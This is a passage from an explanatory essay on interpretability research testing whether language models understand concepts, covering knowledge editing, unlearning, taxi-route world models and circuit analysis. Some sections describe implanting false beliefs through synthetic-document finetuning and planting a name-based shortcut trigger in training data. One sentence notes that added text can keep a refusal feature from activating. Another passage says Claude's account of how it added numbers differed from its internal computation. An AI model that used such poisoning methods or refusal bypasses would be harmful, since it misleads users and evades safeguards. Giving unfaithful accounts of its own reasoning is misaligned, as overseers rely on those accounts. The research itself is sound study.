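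The method can also locate a mistake. Llama answered 82 per cent of the month questions correctly when the step was a year or less, and most of its errors came when it had to count past December. The researchers also tested longer steps, such as twenty months after October. When they copied the states from questions the model had got wrong into addition problems, it gave the correct sum (30 in this example) in 63 per cent of cases. The model had often added correctly and then failed to convert the sum to a month. Someone who saw only the wrong month might have concluded that it couldn't do the addition.

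The study covers two levels, where the month depends on a sum and the sum depends on two numbers. It explains the addition in detail but not the conversion. It also leaves out backward questions, such as which month is four months before July, and other things a person knows about August, such as its weather. The mechanism supports a claim about the order of the months, and the researchers warn that other models may work differently.

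Claude 3.5 Haiku also reuses parts of its addition mechanism in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. It was active in a list of scientific references, just before the year of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. That year is 1995, which is the volume number plus 1959, the year before the journal began. When the researchers replaced this feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the model predicted 1998 instead.

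They also found that the model used many of the same features to find the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. When they replaced the "opposite" features with "synonym" features from an English prompt, the model gave a suitable synonym in each language. However, they had to set the new features to six times their usual strength, so the features they found may be only part of the mechanism.

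### Changing one fact and following the consequences

Another way to test dependencies is to change a fact in the model, which researchers call knowledge editing, and then ask about everything that should follow from the new fact. One method, ROME, makes a small calculated change to the parameters of an MLP so that the model outputs a new fact. Early evaluations mainly checked whether the model output the new fact in different wordings and whether unrelated facts stayed the same.

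*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) added questions about the consequences of each edit. Its benchmark, RippleEdits, contains thousands of edits, each with about 19 to 27 questions. One edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

| Test | Question after the edit | Should the answer change? |
|---|---|---|
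| Logical generalisation | Who are Nicholas Carminowe's siblings? | Yes, to include Prince |
| Composition with a fact about the new sibling | What do Prince's siblings do for a living? | Yes |
| Composition with a fact about something else | Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Yes, because Prince founded it |
| Another name | Who are Prince Roger Nelson's siblings? | Yes |
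| Preservation | Is Tyka Nelson still Prince's sibling? | No |
| Other relations | Who is Prince's mother? | No |

All the questions are within two steps of the edited fact, so the benchmark tests at most two levels of dependency. The researchers kept only edits that had taken effect in the model, and only questions whose supporting facts it could already recall, since a model can't give the new sibling's job if it never had that information.

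The editing methods averaged only 38 to 66 per cent across the models, which ranged from GPT-2 to models from early 2023. They did well when a question used another name for the same person, but much worse on logical consequences. After ROME edited GPT-J, the model answered 53.8 per cent of the logical questions correctly when the edited facts were randomly chosen, but only 5.5 per cent when they were about popular subjects. On GPT-2, three editing methods also changed many facts that should have stayed the same, scoring 34 to 39 per cent on the "other relations" test.

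In samples of ROME's failures, the models kept the old answer in only 20 to 27 per cent of cases. In the rest, they produced a different wrong answer or an "I don't know" response. The edits had usually damaged the related facts.

These results don't show that the models lacked connections between the facts. The researchers also left the parameters alone and put the change in the prompt, introduced by "Imagine that". LLaMA then scored about 29 points higher on average than after editing with ROME. GPT-3, which they tested only in this way, averaged between 78 and 90 per cent. It did much worse on the logical questions, at 31 to 69 per cent, partly because it often declined to answer.

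LLaMA could therefore work out many of the consequences when the new fact was in its prompt, but not when the fact had been edited into its parameters. The edit may have changed what the model outputs about Prince without changing the parts of the model that its other answers depend on. In the Dallas example, changing the shortcut to Austin would leave Texas and its capital as they were. A low score after editing may reflect a poor edit, missing connections, or both, and giving the same change in the prompt helps to tell them apart.

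*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies 100 edits from RippleEdits to models that fill in hidden words instead of writing from left to right. As in the original RippleEdits study, the scores cover only the edits that worked, which numbered from 18 to 99 depending on the model and method. An editing method that succeeds only on easy facts could look better than one that also succeeds on hard ones, so the researchers warn against comparing the average scores directly.

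### How far does an implanted belief reach?

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tests more distant consequences. It measures the depth of a belief by whether the model applies it in related tasks, whether the model keeps it when challenged, and whether the model's internal states resemble those for facts it learned in the ordinary way.

Researchers implanted 24 false facts, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B. Some were plausible news, some subtle technical errors, and others blatantly wrong, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. They compared three methods of implanting them. The first states the fact in a persuasive prompt. The second, AlphaEdit, alters selected parameters. The third, synthetic document finetuning, trains the model on 40,000 invented articles, textbook passages and other documents in which the fact is true, mixed with an equal number of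 ordinary web pages.

One false fact was that cakes normally bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, which needs a baking temperature. They also asked about safety rules in commercial bakeries without mentioning the claim, and had the model estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. The budget is two steps from the claim, because baking temperature affects how long ovens last, which affects maintenance costs. The researchers describe some questions as several logical steps removed from the claim, but they don't report results by number of steps.

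AlphaEdit did poorly on these tests. Prompting and synthetic documents both changed the model's answers to the indirect questions, though less reliably when the claim was blatantly false. A model trained to treat gravity as an inverse-cube force gave different estimates of how likely we are to find planets around other stars.

But the documents had taught the model more than the bare fact. The researchers based each one on a detailed description of a world in which the claim was true, and that description could include the claim's implications. If some documents said that bakery ovens wear out quickly, the model could repeat this without working it out from the temperature. The model also generalised better when trained on varied documents than on paraphrases of the description. This could be because variety builds better connections, or because it covers more of the consequences directly.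 A tester could distinguish between these explanations by removing one consequence from all the documents and then asking the model about it.

The two successful methods produced different results when another model argued against the false belief. Prompted models often gave it up, while models trained on documents usually defended it. In a separate experiment, the researchers implanted six facts this way in Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model. Having it think for up to about 1,200 tokens made almost no difference to how often it gave the false answer.

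The gravity belief was less stable. The model used the inverse cube law when it solved physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Perhaps blatant falsehoods are hard to implant because they conflict with many other things the model has learned. The true law of gravity, for example, is connected to orbits, tides and the motion of falling objects. But the true law also appears often in training text, and repetition alone could make it hard to replace.

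The internal evidence was also mixed. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements tended to classify claims implanted by prompting or documents as true, except for the most blatantly false ones. Stricter probes, which were also trained on implanted facts and used a smaller model, picked out most of the false claims, but not the most plausible ones taught through documents. Even when a probe picks out a false claim, the model may not disbelieve it, because the probe may be responding to the unusual style of the invented documents.

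### Does a removed concept grow back?

In *Truly Part of You*, Yudkowsky suggests asking how you would regenerate a thought if someone deleted it, then how you would do so if you also lost the knowledge you used to regenerate it. Each further deletion tests one level deeper. For "second cousin", a tester would first remove that concept and see whether the model could rebuild it from "great-grandparent", then remove both and see whether it could rebuild them from "grandparent".

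No study described here has done exactly this with a language model, but research on unlearning, which aims to remove information from a model, comes close. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with an invented family. Suppose unlearning removes the fact that Wyatt Ross is Camila Flores's child, but leaves the facts that Xavier Ross is Wyatt's father and that Xavier is Camila's husband. Someone could deduce the removed fact from the two that remain.

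Let K be the facts the model started with, U the facts it has lost, and R a set of rules. The researchers say that the model has deeply unlearned a fact k only if

k ∉ Ω(K \ U, R),

where Ω is everything that follows from the remaining facts when we apply the rules as often as we can. This is the same idea as applying Taşkesen's operator Φ until nothing new appears, so the definition sets no limit on the number of levels.

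The researchers tested four unlearning methods on four models with up to 8 billion parameters, using 400 family relationships among 100 invented people and 48 rules for deducing relationships from one another. The methods could remove a single fact, but they either left enough related facts for someone to deduce it again or destroyed more than 20 per cent of the unrelated facts. A fact can also be deduced in several ways. For more than half of the family facts, the researchers found between 6 and 17 minimal sets of facts, any one of which could be removed to block every deduction.

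The study does not show that a model would make these deductions itself, because the researchers found out which facts it still had and then applied the rules themselves. The model might know both facts about Xavier and never connect them. It might also be right to refuse to conclude that Wyatt is Camila's child, because Wyatt could be Xavier's son from an earlier relationship.

*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) used newer and larger models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B, and characters from the Harry Potter novels. It points out that editing tests usually work forwards, from a changed fact to its consequences, while deep unlearning works backwards, from a fact to whatever supports it. Its search for this support also used names decoded from the model's middle layers, and found routes that the written answers did not reveal.

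They then look for the cheapest set of facts whose removal breaks every route they have found, where a fact costs more if the model is more confident of it. Suppose the target is that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings, and the model has these confidences:

| Supporting fact | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Arthur is Ron's father | 0.9 |
| Arthur is Ginny's father | 0.8 |
| Molly is Ron's mother | 0.9 |
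| Molly is Ginny's mother | 0.7 |

One route goes through Arthur and the other through Molly. Removing the two facts about Ginny breaks both routes with the lowest total weight, 0.8 + 0.7 = 1.5. Wang and colleagues found that removing only the target fact left it recoverable through such routes. But their definition counts a route as intact if the model is confident enough of every fact on it, so this result too shows only that the model has facts it could use, and doesn't show that it connects them.

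A real regrowth test could be based on the same calculation. The tester would remove only the target fact from one copy of the model, and remove both the target fact and the two facts about Ginny from another. If the model uses the family relationships, the first copy should work out that Ron and Ginny are siblings, and the second should not. If both copies still give the right answer, they may be inferring it in a way the tester missed, or the target fact may never have been removed.

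The last possibility is hard to rule out. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) distinguishes removing information from making it harder to reach. It counts information as removed only if the model's parameters after unlearning don't depend on what the answer was. Many unlearning methods may only hide a fact, and we could easily mistake a hidden fact that reappears for one the model has worked out again.

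In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (2024), researchers took models trained to recognise names of people, places and organisations, removed the neurons most important to a concept, and retrained the models until they performed as well as before. The concept tended to return in neurons that had already responded to similar concepts. This suggests that related concepts make relearning easier, but the retraining gave the models new examples, so they didn't have to rebuild the concept from what remained.

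A tester can avoid both problems by never teaching the target. One could train a model on the parents of everyone in several invented families, and on the second cousins in all but one of them. If the model can name the second cousins in the remaining family, it can't be recalling a fact that someone failed to delete.

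## What does it mean when behaviour and internal structure disagree?

Behavioural tests of a model sometimes conflict with examinations of its internal structure. The model may fail a behavioural test even though it contains a sound representation of the concept, or pass one by a method that has little to do with the concept. Both kinds of conflict arose in a study of models trained on taxi rides. Researchers who tested one model's behaviour concluded that it had no coherent map of Manhattan, but others later examined the same model's internals and found one.

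### Testing for a map from outside

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers from scratch on directions for taxi rides. Each ride was a line of text that gave the origin, the destination and a series of turns such as "N", "NE" and "SW". The training data included no map, and the models were trained only to predict what came next. The researchers trained one model on shortest paths, another on shortest paths through maps with randomly altered street lengths, and a third on random walks.

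All three chose a legal turn at least 99 per cent of the time. Such a score can be weak evidence of a map, as Vafa and colleagues show with a version of Connect Four in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full. If the grid is 1,000 rows high, a program can pick columns at random, without using any information about the board, and still make legal moves in more than 99 per cent of positions, because a column is rarely full.

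They therefore devised two tests that cover more than the next move. In these tests, the taxi's state is its current intersection and its destination.

- The compression test compares two routes that end in the same state. On a regular grid, "north, east" and "east, north" lead to the same corner, so the model should accept the same continuations after both.
- The distinction test compares two routes that end in different states. Two corners may allow the same next turn and differ only later, for instance because one street reaches the river after two blocks and the other after five. The model should accept the longer drive from one corner and reject it from the other.

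Suppose routes s<sub>1</sub> and s<sub>2</sub> end in different states. Let B be the set of shortest continuations that are legal from the first state but not from the second, and let M(s) be the continuations the model accepts after route s. (It accepts a continuation if it gives every turn a probability above 1 per cent.) Then

recall = |B ∩ (M(s<sub>1</sub>) \ M(s<sub>2</sub>))| / |B|,

which is the share of the real differences that the model respects. Precision is the share of the differences the model makes that are real. In the compression test, the two states are the same and any difference is a mistake, so a pair of routes passes only if the model makes none. The random Connect Four program would pass every compression test, since it treats all positions alike, but its recall would be zero.

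The model trained on random walks did almost perfectly on distinction, with a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 1.00, but scored only 0.50 on compression. This means that for half of the states, it accepted different continuations depending on how the taxi had got there.

Vafa and colleagues then had this model generate routes for 6,400 pairs of places and tried to draw a map that would fit them. The map had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that would have needed flyovers. When they added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to Manhattan, so random errors did not seem to explain the distortions. The model also handled detours badly. When the researchers forced the taxi to take the model's lowest-rated legal turn 75 per cent of the time, the share of valid routes fell from 99 to 51 per cent. They concluded that the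 model was very far from having recovered the street map.

### Looking for the map inside

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) averaged the random-walk model's activations over rides in which the taxi was at a given intersection, then subtracted the overall average. This gave one direction in activation space for each intersection. They then checked which direction best matched the activations on new rides. For 99.6 per cent of intersections, the best match identified the taxi's position correctly at least nine times out of ten.

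To look for streets, they added the direction for one intersection to the model's activations, gave the model a turn, and measured which of the 4,516 intersection directions grew most. For 76.6 per cent of the streets tested, it was the direction for the intersection that the street leads to. The right intersection was among the top five for 93.3 per cent.

A model could contain a map without using it, so they also changed the model's internal representation of the taxi's location without changing the text. For example, if the taxi was at an intersection where it had to turn west to reach its destination, they subtracted the internal direction for that intersection and added the one for an intersection where it had to turn north. In the 200 cases they used to choose the strength of this edit, the model made the turn required at the new intersection 93 per cent of the time. It never made that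 turn without the edit, and made it 8 per cent of the time when they used directions for random intersections. In a much larger set of cases, the edit worked more than half the time for 94 per cent of the intersections they could test.

The model also had what Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass, a representation of the direction of the destination. When it was removed, more than 99 per cent of turns were still legal, but the taxi reached only 23 per cent of distant destinations, down from 94 per cent. Making legal turns and heading towards a destination are evidently separate abilities in this model, and a fault in either could make a route fail.

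Researchers traced the illegal turns to errors in a third ability, tracking the taxi's position. The model packs thousands of intersections into a small part of its activation space, so the directions that represent them overlap, and activity for one intersection partly activates others. Normally the signal for the true position is much stronger than this interference. But when the taxi has made many turns and is still far from its destination, the signal weakens and the interference grows. A wrong intersection can then become the most active, and the model may choose a turn that would be legal there but not where the taxi is.

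Such situations hardly ever arose in training, where rides typically started 9 turns from the destination. The routes used to reconstruct the map typically started 32 turns away. In a similar set of long rides, 5 per cent of the positions the taxi visited were at least 60 turns into the ride with at least 20 still to go, but 57 per cent of the illegal turns happened at those positions.

Many errors are harmless because intersections with the same legal turns usually have similar directions. If the model confuses two of them, its next turn is still legal, and it can often use its record of recent positions to correct itself afterwards. The Othello models described earlier grouped positions in the same way and lost information as a result. Here the model still represents the separate states, and the grouping seems to make it more robust.

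### Why did half of the compression tests fail?

Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs of routes from the compression test. In all 146, the model's activations after both routes indicated the correct, shared intersection, yet 94 pairs failed the test because the model treated the two routes differently. It is hard to see why it would do this if it recognises that both routes end in the same place.

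The failures came later in the ride. The test samples 30 continuations after one route, often with dozens of turns each, and checks them after the other route. A pair fails if any turn in them falls below the 1 per cent threshold. Thirty continuations of 80 turns give 2,400 chances to fail, so a model that made an error independently on one turn in 2,400, on average, would still fail about 63 per cent of pairs.

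To confirm that distance was lowering the score, the researchers kept 60 pairs of routes fixed and changed only the destination. The compression score was 0.98 for destinations up to four turns away and 0.17 for destinations more than 60 turns away. Even at the longer distances, the shared intersection could still be identified from the activations after nearly every route. The score therefore reflects how well the model handles long trips more than whether it recognises where it is.

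These errors are also not random, which weakens the comparison with randomly corrupted routes. A model that has lost track of its position tends to make turns that are legal somewhere else, and these may distort a reconstructed map more than the same number of random errors would.

Beckmann and colleagues used the diagnosis to design a repair, which strengthened the signal for the correct intersection after every turn. With this change, the share of long rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent, the success rate with forced diversions from 63 to 72 per cent, and the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69. This is good evidence that a weak position signal causes some of the failures. But most of the shortfall on the last two tests remained, so either the repair was incomplete or the model has other faults.

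The next table shows that Vafa and colleagues were also right about the other two models. Its last two columns give the share of intersections whose position researchers could read from the activations at least 90 per cent of the time, and how often a probe correctly predicted where each legal turn leads.

| Trained on | Compression | Distinction (precision, recall) | Readable intersections | Street probe |
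|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.35, 0.20 | 12.7% | 23.5% |
| Shortest paths, altered street lengths | 0.05 | 0.37, 0.24 | 17.1% | 12.2% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 0.99, 1.00 | 99.6% | 89.2% |

The distinction test separates the model with a good map from the two without one, so the behavioural evidence was less misleading than the verdict based on it. A model that can tell almost all states apart but treats the same state inconsistently has probably not failed in the same way as a model without a map.

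This matters to someone who wants to improve the model, since longer training rides might help where a new way of learning maps would not. It makes no difference to someone who only wants to cross town, because a ride that leaves the road has failed whatever the model represents. It also affects what we can say the model understands. The model meets the standard for grounded understanding on rides like those in its training, where it represents how the streets connect and uses this to choose turns, but not on much longer rides. Any claim that a model understands something therefore needs a scope, meaning the cases and conditions over which the claim is meant to hold.

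### Four ways sound structure can fail to show

Queloz and Beckmann, who re-examined the taxi model with a third researcher, describe four ways a model can contain a sound mechanism and still answer wrongly.

A model may have a mechanism for a task but fail at the task because the mechanism doesn't activate. Nikankin and colleagues (2025) found that Llama 3 does arithmetic with a collection of rules of thumb, each of which responds only to numbers in a certain range. A rule might give the right answer outside its range but never activate there. Refusals of dangerous requests are a clearer case. Adding certain text to a request can keep a feature that normally triggers a refusal from activating. The mechanism for refusing must still be there, since the model refuses the same request without the added text.

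The model may also apply an active mechanism to the wrong case, as the taxi model does when it uses a correct map from the wrong position.

Behaviour and internal structure may also disagree because other mechanisms override the one that handles the concept correctly. Queloz and Beckmann cite research on syllogisms that found a circuit for detecting whether a conclusion follows from its premises. Models were more likely to accept "All apples are edible fruits; all edible fruits are fruits; so all apples are fruits" than an equally valid argument concluding that some apples are institutions. The circuit processed the form of the second argument correctly, but mechanisms that respond to how plausible the sentences are interfered with its output. Similarly, Rai and colleagues (2025) studied models that made mistakes in balancing brackets. Amplifying the reliable mechanisms raised accuracy from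 about zero to nearly 100 per cent.

Finally, the model may not have enough computation to finish. A transformer that has to answer at once can do only as many steps as its layers allow. To decide whether two people in an unfamiliar family are second cousins, it may have to find their parents, grandparents and great-grandparents in turn, then compare the lists. If it can write out each generation first, it can read the names back and continue from there. Muennighoff and colleagues (2025), among others, have shown that letting a model use more reasoning tokens can turn failures into successes without changing its parameters.

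Anyone can use these possibilities to excuse a wrong answer by suggesting that the model understands the concept but something got in the way. The claim is worth making only if someone has found the mechanism and shown that activating it, correcting its input, amplifying it or giving it more time produces right answers. Nobody has done this for most failures of large commercial models. Without that evidence, a model that often goes wrong remains unreliable for unknown reasons.

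### Right answers on the wrong basis

The taxi models trained on shortest paths have the opposite problem. The first of them found the true shortest route for 97 per cent of new pairs of places, a more impressive result than any from the random-walk model. But researchers could not find a good map in it, and it was fragile. When they forced it to take the least likely legal turn 1 per cent of the time, the share of valid routes fell from 99 to 66 per cent.

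Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, found a similar contrast on grids of 16 squares with randomly chosen names. A model trained on random walks developed internal coordinates for the squares. When the researchers erased its record of past directions at the eighth of its twelve layers or later, it still completed loops correctly, so by then it had stored its position in some other form. A model trained to find shortest paths depended on that record throughout its layers. It solved every problem of the kind it had trained on, but when tested on crossing a grid of 25 squares from one edge to the other, it succeeded at most 3.6 per cent of the time. The random-walk model still predicted legal steps on the larger grid with 98.3 per cent accuracy, though that is an easier task.

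In both studies the shortcut came from the training data, and researchers had to work out what it was. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) planted one themselves in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*. They trained GPT-2 to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and inserted the name of one of two actors into 0.3 per cent of the training reviews. The "good" actor appeared only in positive reviews and the "bad" actor only in negative ones. They then tested the model on about 10,000 other reviews, using each review with its original actor's name and with each of the two planted names.

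| Review | "Good" actor | Original actor | "Bad" actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 96.8% correct | 84.1% | 54.3% |
| Negative | 33.4% correct | 69.9% | 87.4% |

The model was right about 92 per cent of the time when the name agreed with the review, but only about 44 per cent of the time when they disagreed, which is worse than guessing. A test drawn from the same source as the training data would include only cases where the two agree, so it would make the model look better than it is.

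An early layer of the model retrieved information linked to the actor's name. A few attention heads (the parts of a layer that move information between tokens) in the last layers then used this to push the answer towards "positive" or "negative". The information they took from the name could not reflect anything later in the review, because each token in GPT-2 can draw only on earlier ones. With these heads switched off, a misleading name lowered accuracy by an average of 6 percentage points instead of 30, and accuracy with the original names changed by less than one point.

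So the model could judge many of these reviews by their content, but the name often overrode that judgement. If the review praised the film and mentioned the "good" actor, the content and the name led to the same answer, and nobody could tell from the answer which had determined it. Eshuijs and colleagues planted an unusually simple shortcut in an old model. Natural shortcuts may involve many words at once and be much harder to isolate.

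### Can two networks behave identically and still differ?

Better questions would have exposed the shortcut in the film-review experiment, but *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where no question could. It compares two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network computes the colour of each point in the picture from its position, so the picture shows the network's output for every input it will ever receive.

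The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where people picked the images they liked from sets of 15. A program then made variations of the networks that had drawn the chosen pictures, and after many rounds someone arrived at the skull without having set out to find it. The researchers made the second network by giving the same arrangement of neurons random weights and training it in the usual way to reproduce the finished picture, and the two skulls look identical.

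Since every neuron also has a value at each point, the researchers could draw a picture of what each one computes. In the first network, the left and right halves of these pictures match from the early layers onwards, and different neurons handle the outline, the eyes and the mouth. The second network builds the skull from irregular patches that show no symmetry until the output. Changing one weight in the first network might make the mouth taller or close one eye, while such changes in the second smear the whole image.

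Kumar and colleagues describe the second network as having a "fractured entangled representation". It is fractured because the network handles one regularity, the symmetry of the face, in several disconnected places, and entangled because parts that should be independent affect one another. They argue that this makes a network harder to adapt, since widening the skull would require changing both halves separately.

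The difference doesn't matter if all we want is this skull. The comparison also doesn't show that language models are like the second network. The researchers compared three pictures in detail, and the Picbreeder networks were the rare successes of a long search guided by people. The researchers acknowledge that this is a toy setting, and their case about larger models rests mostly on analogy and on odd failures. For example, GPT-3 correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers, but in all three attempts it gave ten as the total of three chickens, two ducks and four geese. This suggests that its method of adding depended on what it was counting. However, Llama uses a shared mechanism to add numbers and months, which is evidence that a language model can also keep one method for many uses.

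### Can a model tell us how it reached an answer?

When a model's answers don't reveal its method, asking the model may not reveal it either. Claude said it had added 36 and 59 using the method taught in school, but its internal activity showed a different one. Queloz and Beckmann describe one pathway that put the total at roughly 92 and another that used only the final digits, 6 and 9, to establish that the answer ended in 5. Together these give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

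The calculation was sound, since two rough methods together gave an exact answer. The explanation correctly described how to add, but not how the model had done it. A model could have learned to explain addition from the many texts that teach it, without using that explanation to do its own sums. This is the converse of a potemkin, in which the explanation is right but the performance is wrong.

The reasoning that a model writes before its answer is a better source, because the model can use what it has written. But it is still output, and a model could take a shortcut without mentioning it. A shortcut mentioned in the reasoning is useful evidence that the model took it. Otherwise, the tester should still check by changing the question so that the suspected shortcut would lead to a wrong answer.

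### Fractured or polyphonic?

Freeborn, like Queloz and Beckmann, thinks that neural networks can understand things and expects to find a mixture of good and bad mechanisms inside them. Freeborn disagrees with the other two about how to describe the mixture.

Freeborn calls such understanding fractured compared with an ideal scientific theory. Such a theory explains many cases with a few general principles, whereas a trained network often has many local rules. A small change can move an input outside the region where those rules work. The network's internal quantities may not match the natural ones, such as an orbit's shape, and it may also rely on patterns that hold only in its training data.

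There are three reasons to expect this. A large network is flexible enough to fit its data with a patchwork of rules. Training improves the network in small steps, so it may reach a patchwork before it reaches a more general solution. Once the patchwork works well enough, training puts little pressure on the network to reorganise.

Freeborn also describes an exception. A small transformer learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113, so that 110 + 5 gives 2. It trained on 60 per cent of the possible pairs and soon got those right, but did badly on the rest. Much later, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose sharply to nearly perfect. By then, its internal activity had a simple structure that depended on the sum. The training penalised large parameters, which favours simpler solutions. Earlier work found that without this penalty the network keeps memorising.

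Queloz and Beckmann object that "fractured" suggests a unity that has been lost. They prefer "polyphonic", meaning many-voiced, and compare a model to a jury whose members change every day. Each new panel reads the notes left by earlier panels and adds its own. Some jurors are experts and others go by a witness's manner, but the jury has to deliver one verdict. That verdict may be excellent even though no juror understood the whole case. Having several mechanisms can also make a model more robust. When researchers suppressed a part of GPT-2 that helps it recall the right name in a sentence, other parts in later layers took over.

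On this view, the important question is whether some sound combination of mechanisms controls the answer, and how reliably. Queloz and Beckmann call this reliability the "hold" that a model's understanding has over its behaviour. A model with a good mechanism and a weak hold may need only better coordination. They cite a 2026 experiment by Venhoff and colleagues on a reasoning model and the base model it came from. The base model already contained the activity patterns for moves such as planning, checking and backtracking. Using a simple classifier to choose the next move and nudge the base model towards it closed most of the gap between the two models.

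The two readings are closer than their names suggest. Freeborn notes that people, too, walk, catch balls and use language without deriving what they do from general principles, and accepts that this is real understanding. But if a patchwork of rules gave sound answers to every question within the stated scope, it would meet Queloz and Beckmann's standard, while Freeborn would still say that it fell short of the scientific ideal.

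Freeborn interprets Llama 3's rules of thumb for arithmetic as a sign that the model has found some real patterns but has not learned the general rules. Queloz and Beckmann use the same finding to show that a suitable mechanism can lie dormant. Researchers could help decide between these interpretations by activating one of the rules on numbers outside its usual range. A right answer would mean that the model had a more general ability than it normally used, while a wrong answer would mean that the rule was only local.

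The evidence favours a different explanation for each type of taxi model. The random-walk model has a good internal map but uses it unreliably, and strengthening one signal improves its navigation. The shortest-path models have little of a map, so helping them use it better probably wouldn't improve their navigation much.

How we interpret the disagreement also affects what we should expect when someone tries to correct a model. Backup mechanisms that protect an ability from damage can also protect a mistake from correction. If a model stores the same false belief in several places, a developer who corrects only one copy may see the right answer in tests, then get the old answer when a differently worded question activates another copy.

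## How can structural tests mislead?

In the taxi study, researchers looked inside the model and corrected a conclusion that others had drawn from its behaviour. But researchers can also misread a model's internals. They may think they have found a concept that the model doesn't have, or miss one because it takes a form they didn't expect.

### When the map does the work

An interchange intervention copies internal states from the network's run on one input into its run on another. The tester first needs an alignment map, which specifies what in the network corresponds to each step of the hypothesis. The simplest map assigns each step its own neurons. A linear map assigns each step one or more directions in activation space. More flexible maps can combine the activations in any way.

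Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that an unrestricted map can match any algorithm for a task to any network that solves the task. Their assumptions are fairly weak. The two most important are that different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, and that for each possible answer, every layer has some pattern of activations that leads to it.

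For example, suppose the hypothesis is that a network adds x, y and z by first computing x + y, but the network really starts with y + z. When the input is 1, 2, 3, a flexible map can identify the whole input from the activations, because no other input produces them. The map can then calculate x + y = 3 itself. The tester replaces this 3 with 9, the value of x + y for the source input 4, 5, 6. The map translates the result back into the activations that the network would produce for 4, 5, 3, and the network outputs 12, as the hypothesis predicts. The network therefore passes a test for computing x + y, even though only the map computed it.

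Sutter and colleagues showed that such maps can be learned in practice. They used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters and a task about names. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, the model should answer "Juana". They tested the hypothesis that the model first works out whether the giver was named first or second. With a flexible map, untrained models of every size, with random parameters, matched this hypothesis perfectly. The two smallest models never learned the task, but they still matched the hypothesis after training, though less exactly.

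Linear maps gave more plausible results. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. The score with a linear map followed the model's own performance and came close to perfect only at the end, while the score with the most flexible map was nearly perfect throughout. A linear map has much less capacity to compute the answer itself, so a high score is better evidence about the network. But the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task, so it may also have computed part of the answer. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) goes further and uses only linear maps that can't magnify the activations.

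A test limited to linear maps could miss a concept that the network stores in a more complicated way. Small networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols do store them non-linearly. However, *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case in pretrained language models of a non-linear representation serving as a step in an algorithm.

A better safeguard is to test the map on new material. Sutter and colleagues' theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but not that a tester could learn it from a limited number of examples or that it would work on new ones. When they trained a flexible map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, it scored low. If the map had captured how the model represents the giver, changing the names should have made little difference.

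### Many circuits for one behaviour

Even with a restricted map, more than one explanation may pass the test. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studied networks small enough to check exhaustively. One of them computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network could compute this in several ways. It could check whether at least one input is true and whether both are, then answer "true" if only the first check succeeds. Or it could check separately for "only the first is true" and "only the second is true".

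The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. The researchers looked for circuits that gave the right answers with the rest of the network removed, and found 85. On average, each circuit could be interpreted as a series of logical steps in about 536 ways, all consistent with its neurons' activity. The researchers also started from two algorithms and looked for places in the network that matched their steps. Both algorithms fitted, and there were 159 ways to match them to the network with perfect interchange accuracy.

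The problem was worse in larger networks. Increasing the size of the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. The number fell as networks had to compute more logical functions at once, up to about four, perhaps because they had less spare capacity.

"Exclusive or" has only four combinations of inputs, so explanations can fit it unusually easily. "Second cousin" applies to countless families, which a tester could use to rule out far more rival explanations. This gives some hope that the problem would shrink, but doesn't show that it would. Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, and they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models needs to show why.

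They discuss three replies. The first is to accept any explanation that predicts the network's behaviour and lets people control it. The second is to make the tests stricter, for example by requiring a reason for every part of the network that the explanation leaves out. The third is to require an explanation to pass several different kinds of test. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't solve the problem, because a rival with one more neuron may be just as good.

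When several explanations pass the same structural tests, how much the ambiguity matters depends on the claim. In the preeclampsia case, a doctor wants to know whether the model's question depends on a diagnosis. If every explanation that passes the tests includes that dependency, the doctor doesn't need to know which one is right. But if some of them link the symptom words directly to the question, the tests have not shown that the model used a diagnosis.

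Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, also found many different circuits in GPT-2 that could do the same task, one like the task about Juana and Kristi. They searched for a small set of connections that could do the task when all the others contributed nothing, then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections. Two of the resulting circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, out of about 32,500 in the model. Both chose the right name every time, but they shared only 96 connections. Two random selections of those sizes would share about 46 on average. Over twenty searches, the circuits were right more than 99 per cent of the time, and only 11 connections appeared in all of them. Without the penalty, only 20 did.

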